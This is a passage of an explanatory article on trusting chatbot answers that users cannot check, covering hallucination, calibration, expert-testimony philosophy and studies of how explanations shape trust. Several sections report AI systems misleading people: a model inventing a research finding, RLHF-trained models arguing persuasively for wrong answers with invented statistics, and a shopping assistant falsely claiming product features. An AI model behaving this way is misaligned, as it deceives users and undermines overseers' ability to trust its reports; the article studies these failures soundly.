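# Relying on a language model for answers you cannot check, and whether asking it to think again helps

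## What is an answer you cannot check?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them questions they once took to a reference book or a professional, such as what a lab result means, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or what to do with a small inheritance. Pew Research Center figures show that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and 25% to work out what is causing their symptoms. People mostly ask such questions because they do not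 know the answer, so they often cannot judge the reply.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary said the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper actually reports on poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. Illingworth and Jack read the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year. "I caught this only because the paper is mine," Illingworth writes. The summary was well written, in the confident tone of an abstract, and he remarks that a precise figure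 makes a sentence feel checked.

This is one anecdote, and Illingworth adds that, in his experience, the models have improved a good deal since. He now mostly sees real sources with summaries that overstate them. That error is no easier to see from the summary alone.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The model does not copy the reply from a store of verified facts. Many chatbots can now search the web first, which gives the model better material, but it still composes the reply token by token.

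These probabilities come from training, not from rules that developers write. In the first stage, pretraining, a program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a huge collection of existing text well. In later stages, developers train the model further to give helpful replies, often using human ratings. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. A user who doubts a figure of 27% therefore cannot check it by looking inside the model.

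OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns what statements of a given kind look like. That is enough when correctness follows a regular pattern, as it does in spelling, and large models hardly ever misspell a word. But many facts follow no pattern. The paper gives the example of a program trained on labelled photographs of pets. With enough examples it can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a picture. Similarly, a language model that has never seen a particular date can still produce one in the right form. Researchers call a plausible but false statement like this a hallucination.

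*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how errors arise. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. For facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because the number of facts seen once is a guide to the number never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The result holds even if every sentence in the training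 text is true. But it describes only the pretraining stage, in an idealised setting, and a developer can in principle train the model afterwards to reply that it does not know.

Developers have done this only in part, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are tested. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that declines to answer has none. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

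A language model produces false answers by the same process as true ones, so both take the same form. For an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a year and a title that would suit a thesis on machine learning, but all the titles and years were wrong. The replies also disagreed with each other, which a person who asked only one chatbot would not have seen.

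*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a model's internal state, or the probability it assigned to its answer, partly separated true statements from false ones. This evidence counts against the strong form of a claim made by some researchers, that nothing inside a model corresponds to truth. One of them is Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, who argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that a model cannot tell its own hallucinations from facts because it "cannot represent truth in the first place". He is more convincing when he says that readers mistake fluency for knowledge. Chatbots do not normally display the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, so users have only the text to judge by.

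A model can have all the facts and still draw a faulty conclusion from them, so not every wrong answer is a hallucination. The distinction matters to researchers who want to fix the fault, but it helps users very little because bad reasoning reads as smoothly as an invented fact.

### Uncheckable for whom?

An uncheckable question is one whose answer a particular user cannot verify with the knowledge, tools and time at hand. The definition names a user because the same question can be trivial for one person to check and impossible for another. If the question is what Illingworth and Jack found in their workshops, Illingworth can check the answer from memory, a stranger with the paper open can check it in a few minutes, and a stranger with only the summary cannot check it at all. Whether a person can check an answer also depends on circumstances. A parent with a feverish child at three in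 the morning may be unable to verify a dose that a pharmacist would confirm at nine. Some parts of an answer can also be checkable when others are not. Anyone with a search engine could have caught the wrong year in Illingworth's summary, but they still would not have known whether the 27% was right.

Someone else could check the answers to most of the medical and legal questions that people ask chatbots. A pharmacist knows whether two drugs interact, and a lawyer can look up the notice period for a tenancy. The obstacle is the time and money it takes to reach that person. Other answers can be checked only by waiting, such as a forecast that a rash will clear within a week or that house prices in a town will rise. The outcome usually comes after the user has had to act, and it can mislead. An event correctly given an 80% chance will still fail to happen one time in five, so a single outcome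 is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Nobody can yet check some answers, such as an explanation of what causes a disease that medicine does not understand. A good reply to such a question states the uncertainty. A definite reply should make the user suspicious, but only a user who already knows that the question is open will be.

Almost all the questions in experiments on chatbot accuracy can be checked by someone other than the user, because researchers need an answer key. The results are less certain to hold for forecasts and open questions.

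What a user can do with an answer also depends on what they already know. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, describe three situations. In one, the user knows neither the answer nor the field. This user is unsure of the reply and asks the model to think again, but can judge the answer only by whether it changes.

Sometimes the user already knows the answer and asks the model to reconsider only when it is wrong. The model often fixes the mistake and so looks skilled at correcting itself. But this user never asks it to reconsider a right answer, which it might have abandoned almost as readily. Pawitan and Holmes call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its handler. Such a demonstration is therefore poor evidence that asking again helps someone who doesn't know the answer. They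 also describe a worse variant, in which a user with a fixed opinion keeps prompting until the model agrees, then cites it as an independent expert.

Pawitan and Holmes think a model may be most productive for a user who does not know the answer but knows the field well enough to recognise a good one. The model suggests answers and the user judges them. Software can sometimes do the judging instead. For example, AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, pairs a language model that makes suggestions with a program that tests them.

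The subject here is the newcomer, someone who knows neither the answer nor the field. Experts are newcomers outside their own field, as when a surgeon has a question about inheritance tax. If the model offers no sources, a newcomer can rely only on the model's answer. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) likens this to relying on another person's testimony.

### Being right and being sure

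It is easy to confuse whether an answer is right, how confident the user feels, and how confident the user is entitled to be. Whether the answer is right does not depend on anyone's confidence in it. The confidence a user is entitled to depends on the evidence, and it should match the share of right answers among all those that would look just like this one to this user. Someone who is 80% sure on good grounds has therefore made no mistake if the answer turns out to be wrong, while a newcomer who feels certain of an answer that happens to be right has been lucky.

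Surveys of users measure only how people feel about the answers. Kikuchi and colleagues found that, of the Americans who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and 48% call it somewhat helpful. People are warier about money. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) describes a Gallup and Edward Jones poll in which about 20% of Americans had recently used AI for financial advice, but fewer than one in three had some or a great deal of confidence in it, compared with 79% for human advisers. Neither survey measured whether the advice was right, so we can't tell from them which group's attitude is more accurate.

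Suppose a model answers 100 questions of the same kind and gets 80 right on the first attempt. Its base rate for that kind of question is 80%. Three users read all 100 answers and note how sure they are of each.

| How sure the user is | How many answers are right | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sure of all 100 | 80 of 100 | Too confident by 15 points | None |
| 80% sure of all 100 | 80 of 100 | Exact | None |
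| 96% sure of 50, 64% sure of the other 50 | 48 of the first 50, 32 of the rest | Exact | Some |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, 80 of which are right, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 20 are wrong.

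Being suspicious of every answer does not help a user tell the right ones from the wrong ones. If that user threw out half of the answers at random, about 10 of the discarded answers would be wrong and 40 would be right. Clark and colleagues borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's distinction between two risks of any inquiry, error (believing something false) and ignorance (failing to believe something true). Blanket distrust reduces error but increases ignorance. To reduce both, a user needs a sign that appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

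Steyvers and colleagues measure how much information about a model's uncertainty fails to reach the reader. Their "calibration gap" is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the confidence implied by its internal probabilities. Their "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well people and those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. In a made-up example, the model gives its chosen answer, which is wrong, a probability of 46%, but a person who reads its explanation is 95% sure the answer is right.

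For a newcomer with no such sign, the justified level of confidence is the base rate, but that rate differs from one kind of question to the next, as capitals and birthdays show, and a newcomer may not know which kind a question belongs to. The training text covers many times over whether a common painkiller is safe with a common blood thinner, but it may contain only one sentence that answers a question about a rarely prescribed drug. The two questions look alike to a person who has heard of neither drug.

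## Why can't a newcomer to a subject tell a good answer from a bad one?

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that two drugs are safe together because different liver enzymes break them down. To judge this answer on its merits, the reader would need knowledge they lacked when they asked: whether the claim about the enzymes is true, whether it is enough to make the combination safe, and whether the drugs could interact in some other way.

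The problem goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig gave it a modern form in papers from 1985 and 1991. He argued that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on experts for much of what they believe. Hardwig called this trust blind because laypeople do not have the experts' reasons for their conclusions. He did not advise against it, since he held that people can gain knowledge this way.

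In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replied that the trust need not be blind. A patient who cannot follow a cardiologist's reasons for choosing a drug may still have reasons to think that the cardiologist has good ones. He listed five sources of such indirect evidence that a layperson could use to decide which expert to believe: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Goldman was writing about human experts. For a language model, some of this evidence is still available, but some is almost entirely missing.

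### Five kinds of evidence

An expert's arguments give a layperson limited help because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the layperson cannot establish from personal knowledge whether they are true. The statement about liver enzymes is an example. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something from how a debate between experts goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. But a chatbot's answer normally comes without a reply from an opposing expert. A user can ask the model to argue against itself, but the same model then writes both sides, so the debate no longer compares one expert's knowledge with another's.

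A newcomer can still check the parts of an answer that take no knowledge of the subject to judge. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science. The reply said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who has never heard of the thesis can see from its name that this is wrong, and has good reason to distrust the rest of the reply. But the absence of such an obvious error doesn't show that an answer is right, because many wrong answers contain none.

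Agreement among experts seems more promising, since a layperson can count heads without understanding the subject. But Goldman points out that a guru with a thousand devoted followers is no more credible than the guru alone. What matters is whether the second expert would have noticed if the first had been wrong. In symbols, if X asserts a claim H and Y then agrees, the agreement adds evidence only if

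P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

If a colleague endorses 80% of a doctor's correct diagnoses and also 80% of the wrong ones, the colleague's agreement is no evidence that a diagnosis is right. If the colleague endorses 80% of the correct diagnoses but only 20% of the wrong ones, agreement quadruples the odds that the diagnosis is right. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but disputes the formal argument against it and holds that an opinion can sometimes add weight even when it depends on another. Chatbots make agreement harder to judge because they have absorbed the writing of many experts but give a single answer. That answer may reflect a consensus or one stray sentence, and the user cannot tell which. Asking a second chatbot may not help, because its answer may not be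 independent of the first.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, because a degree records examiners' judgement that a student has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. A model's nearest equivalent is its score on exams and similar tests, such as MedQA in medicine and LegalBench in law. A high score is better evidence than anything a newcomer could gather alone, but it may not show how well the model will answer the newcomer's question. An exam question normally supplies the facts needed to answer it, whereas newcomers often leave out an important fact because they do not know it is important. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, add that most factual tests consist of narrow questions drawn from fixed collections of text. They want developers to agree on a standard of competence for each field, and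 experts to supervise the tests, before models take on specialist roles.

A human expert's interests and biases are among the easier things for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model has no salary or career to protect, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts as a possible advantage over human authorities. However, the company that trains the model wants people to keep using it. Training can also bias the model towards what the user seems to want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out mathematically how flawed human ratings can strengthen this bias. Disclosure forms don't list this kind of bias, because its direction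 changes with the user.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a field can still check some of an expert's past answers, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can) at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner cannot say which repair will fix it but can tell afterwards whether the repair worked.

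A correct answer proves less if it could easily have been a lucky guess. Someone who tosses a coin to answer five yes-or-no questions will get them all right one time in 32, but someone who names the one faulty part among several hundred has almost certainly not guessed. Correctly diagnosing a boiler fault is therefore stronger evidence of a chatbot's ability than correctly answering "yes" to a question about two drugs.

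It is harder to judge the next answer from past successes. When a human expert is repeatedly right, the natural explanation is that they have a body of knowledge and a method for using it, and both should carry over to other questions in the field. Magnus argues that this inference often fails for chatbots. ChatGPT 3.5 gave him quite good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, but made false statements about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers. A reader who knew about inductive risk and used it to test the model would have trusted what it said about the thesis. Later models have much more knowledge, but even with a current model, correct answers on the familiar parts of a field are weak evidence that it will be right about the obscure parts or about another field.

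A model's track record is easier to measure than a doctor's because everyone who uses a particular version of the model uses the same program. Researchers can test that version on thousands of questions and publish the results for all its users, while few patients could get anything similar for their own doctor. A measured track record therefore remains the most useful kind of evidence for judging a model, provided that the test questions resemble the user's question and the developer has not changed the model since the test.

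*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that, even when a layperson is judging human experts, the five kinds of evidence will not reliably move them from doubt to a better justified judgement. Goldman himself saw cause for "neither elation nor gloom".

### Why polish is a weaker sign from a model

Most people judge a chatbot's answer by whether it is fluent, detailed and firm and explains its reasoning, and do not look up test scores. These are sensible things to notice in a person, because someone who learns to write like a physicist usually picks up a good deal of physics on the way. Magnus takes this point from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who distinguish skill in the language of a subject from the ability to contribute to it. It also takes a person effort to find an exact figure or write out a long explanation, and a lawyer who is firmly and repeatedly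 wrong will lose clients.

A language model's right and wrong answers both come out fluent, detailed and firm, so these qualities do little to help a newcomer tell them apart. Inventing a figure such as 27% takes the model no more work than giving a correct one, and it doesn't lose clients when it is wrong.

People can fake these signs too. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who observed that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for a convincing manner, as in the courts. Sounding polished used to take talent or expensive coaching, but a chatbot sounds polished in every reply.

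A worked explanation is stronger evidence for a reader who can check its reasoning, but a newcomer mostly sees that there are steps and that they lead to the conclusion. Marchal and colleagues also cite research in which a model's displayed reasoning was a plausible story for an answer already fixed, not a faithful account of how the model had reached it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning makes a model seem more human and more knowledgeable, which encourages users to defer to it. References can also mislead a reader who does not open them. Clark and colleagues cite a study in which randomly assigned citations increased users' trust.

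Magnus goes further and, like Quattrociocchi, denies that a chatbot has any grasp of truth, because it models how people talk but not the world they talk about. Millière and Buckner, in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), describe philosophers as still divided on this, with some crediting language models with human-like capacities and others seeing only shallow pattern matching. Magnus himself discusses a small model, trained on records of the board game Othello, that developed an internal representation of the board. The argument about polish holds either way, because a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still write its mistakes as fluently as everything else.

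### Training on human approval

Some researchers suspect that training makes wrong answers more convincing, not just more fluent. Developers commonly refine a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. But raters can reward only what looks right to them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they often prefer a confident but slightly wrong answer to an accurate one that hedges.

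In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion on two small models. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. The other model wrote short programs, and ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The students could run the program and write their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions, both before and after RLHF.

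The researchers trained two versions of the passage model with RLHF. One used a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. For programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people checking code tend to write only a few simple tests.

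| Task and reward | Change in answers people approved | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, ChatbotArena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the ChatbotArena version. Before RLHF, the passage model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. Afterwards, it argued consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed evaluators'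 tests more often, even though evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this was due to RLHF itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. The training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but not correct answers. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll restored the full text in the ChatbotArena version and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two set-ups. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead,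 but think that the faults inflated the reported effect. In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended their design as realistic. They wrote that many companies cut long texts in training, and that human raters who are short of time cannot check long documents either.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is poor evidence about approval training in general, but it is a fair illustration of what can happen when whoever gives the rewards cannot check the answers. Training improved accuracy when the reward model had access to the text, but could improve little except the argument when it did not. Paid raters who judge answers on medicine or law without knowing the field are in much the same position as a newcomer.

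In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3-8b, act as a shopping assistant and controlled what information it had about each product. After RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, the model claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 84.5% of cases where it had no information about the feature, up from 20.9%. Where its information showed that the feature was missing, such claims rose somewhat less, from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These beliefs changed much less than the claims did, so training mainly changed what the model reported rather than what it believed. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for commercial chatbots, but the result shows that training for approval can make a model's claims less faithful to the information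 it has.

### Trust by default and trust in an instrument

Some philosophers would say that all this asks too much of the listener. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what others present as true, as long as they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Richard Foley thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we know nothing about their reliability. Requiring evidence of reliability looks hopeless to them, because nobody has checked enough of what other people say to show that people are generally reliable. Goldman is not sure it is hopeless, because small children hear adults talk about things they can both see, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and so get early evidence that speakers mostly talk about things they know.

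Clark and colleagues observe that a user who accepts an unsourced answer from a chatbot is probably trusting by default in this way. Whether the permission extends to machines is disputed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's statements can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. A pharmacist accepts responsibility for the pharmacy's advice, but it is often unclear who, if anyone, does so for a chatbot's reply. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, is more permissive and proposes treating an AI system, where appropriate, as if it were a human witness.

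Even when the speaker is a person, default trust gives way to contrary evidence. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Learning how language models work need not undermine trust in the same way, because a good model is right about many subjects most of the time, while the blindfolded speaker could be right only by luck. Whether to trust a chatbot by default therefore depends on how often it is right about the kind of question being asked. People who regard the model as an instrument also start from how often it is right.

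Philosophers call it reliabilism when a source is held to justify belief as long as it tracks the truth reliably. People believe a thermometer, for example, without supposing that it is honest. Marchal and colleagues apply this view to AI. Lange defines a version called AI preemptionism, which holds that if a system reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its output rather than add the two together. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A newcomer who follows it every time will also get 90 right. One who picks 20 of the answers at random and replaces them with coin tosses can expect to get only 82 right. Lange grants that the argument is especially persuasive for a layperson who doesn't already have an opinion.

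He objects that AI systems give few signs of failure. A human expert may hesitate or make a visible slip in logic, but a system that only returns an output does neither. He therefore recommends deferring to a reliable system except in four cases: the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system probably did not consider. Newcomers can sometimes use the last exception, since they know things about their own case that they have not told the chatbot. They have the most trouble with the first, because recognizing that a question lies outside the system's proven field takes some knowledge of the subject.

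The comparison with a thermometer also fails here, because a thermometer measures one quantity over a stated range, while a chatbot answers questions about anything. Magnus points out that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the model, the topic and the wording of the question, and can change whenever the company updates the software. No single figure can therefore describe its reliability. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) finds that beliefs acquired from chatbots do not classify easily with beliefs acquired from instruments, and proposes a new classification.

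The instrument view works best for questions similar to those the model has been tested on. If a model has correctly answered 95% of questions about common drug combinations, a user has good reason to rely on it for two common drugs, even without understanding its explanation. The figure is much weaker evidence for questions about a rarely prescribed drug, but a newcomer can often find out how common a drug is, which helps them judge whether the figure applies.

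## How well do people do when they judge answers they cannot check?

Most people judge a chatbot's answer by how it reads. Researchers can measure how well this works by showing people answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

Two figures summarize the results: the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. The gap between them is a simple measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of both, or 10% of both, has a gap of zero.

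A related measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust depends on the model as well as the person. Someone who accepts answers at random will have a false trust of about 50% if half of the model's answers are wrong, but only about 5% if 5% are wrong.

### What an explanation adds

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted participants who could follow an answer but not verify it. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned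 $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. Everyone saw the problem and R1's answer, and four of the groups also saw an explanation. Depending on the group, this was R1's full reasoning (the long text it produces before answering), a summary of that reasoning, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots display, or an explanation that another model wrote afterwards. The other model either argued that the answer was right or gave arguments for and against it.

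| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

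People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The best two groups, who saw the full reasoning or the arguments for and against, reached 60.4%. It is much clearer that no group did well than that explanations helped, because the improvement was 6.6 percentage points and the margin of error is roughly ten points either way.

Full reasoning and one-sided explanations made people more willing to accept answers, but mainly when the answers were right. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points and of wrong answers by about four. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that such explanations persuade people without informing them.

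A one-sided explanation could make a wrong answer more acceptable, because the model writes a supporting case for whatever answer it is given. Arguments on both sides give readers an objection they could not have thought of themselves. In Palod and colleagues' figures, two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Summaries did the same to a lesser extent, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided format as the only one that did both.

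After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided explanations, although a different model had written these afterwards, and for only 56.5% of R1's actual reasoning. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Answers whose reasoning people found unhelpful were somewhat more likely to be wrong, so confusion was a weak but real warning sign, but feeling that they understood was very little evidence that an answer was right.

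Earlier experiments also found that explanations raise trust in general. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read the explanations it gives by default. Palod and colleagues cite this result and one by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

### Results by familiarity

Before seeing each answer, participants in Palod and colleagues' study said whether they knew the solution at once, might work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the answers correctly.

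| What people saw with the problem | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Answer and summary of reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The participants in the right-hand column are closest to a newcomer's position. When they saw only the answer, they did no better than chance. One-sided explanations barely helped, and 53.6% of the answers that people accepted after reading one were wrong. This rate of false trust was lowest with full reasoning, at 43.9%, and slightly higher with arguments for and against, at 45.9%. The paper's summary recommends arguments on both sides for people who are unsure whether they can solve the problem, but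 its figures support this best for people who thought they might solve it.

When people saw only the answer, those who thought they might be able to solve the problem did as badly as those who could not. When people who thought they might solve it saw arguments for and against the answer, they got 64% right. People who said they knew the solution did well without an explanation, but those who saw the full reasoning or both sides of the argument did markedly worse. These differences may be due to chance, because splitting about 200 judgements three ways leaves some small groups.

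People with no science background might do worse still, since even the participants in the right-hand column had studied science at school. The researchers chose them for this reason, because they expected someone with no background to find every explanation equally hard to understand.

### When the advice is always wrong

A person who cannot judge an answer can say that they don't know instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people still do this when a model offers them an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

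The researchers picked details that few web pages were likely to mention, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent its answers. Nearly all its answers were wrong. In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could request the model's answer to each question, and in the fifth, the answer appeared automatically.

Without AI, and with no money at stake, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI available, they declined between 1% and 6%. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% right and people with it got 9.2%. In one experiment, people rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

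People with AI gave fewer correct answers, and the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so some of those with AI must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. If the wrong answers had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, the number of correct answers would not have been lower.

Three of the experiments also paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining to answer. With money at stake, people who could choose whether to see the model's answer requested it less often, and people with AI available got between 14% and 17% right. They still declined far less often than people without AI. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of these rules at every question, those without AI got 27% right and declined 41%, which works out to an average loss of about half a cent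 per question. Those with AI got 16% right and declined 8%, an average loss of about six cents per question.

A study in which the advice is always wrong cannot measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it gives them no right answers to accept. It also cannot show that people were foolish to follow the model. Participants could not easily have known that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the model fail, and if the chatbots they had used before were usually right, following the advice was reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since this tool was unreliable, but people could act only on what they believed about it. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. They also found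 that stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these questions correctly, although all those they tried failed on the hardest one.

People seem to become less accurate and more confident even when only some of the AI's advice is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

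### When people know that the model is usually right

Most users, unlike the film-quiz participants, have a model that is usually right and know that it is sometimes wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in two studies in *Confirmation bias*. They wrote questions with two possible answers about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language whose grammar very few people know. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

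In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. For each question, they made their own guess, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked them directly beforehand.

Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% for their own guesses to 71% for their final answers, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers.

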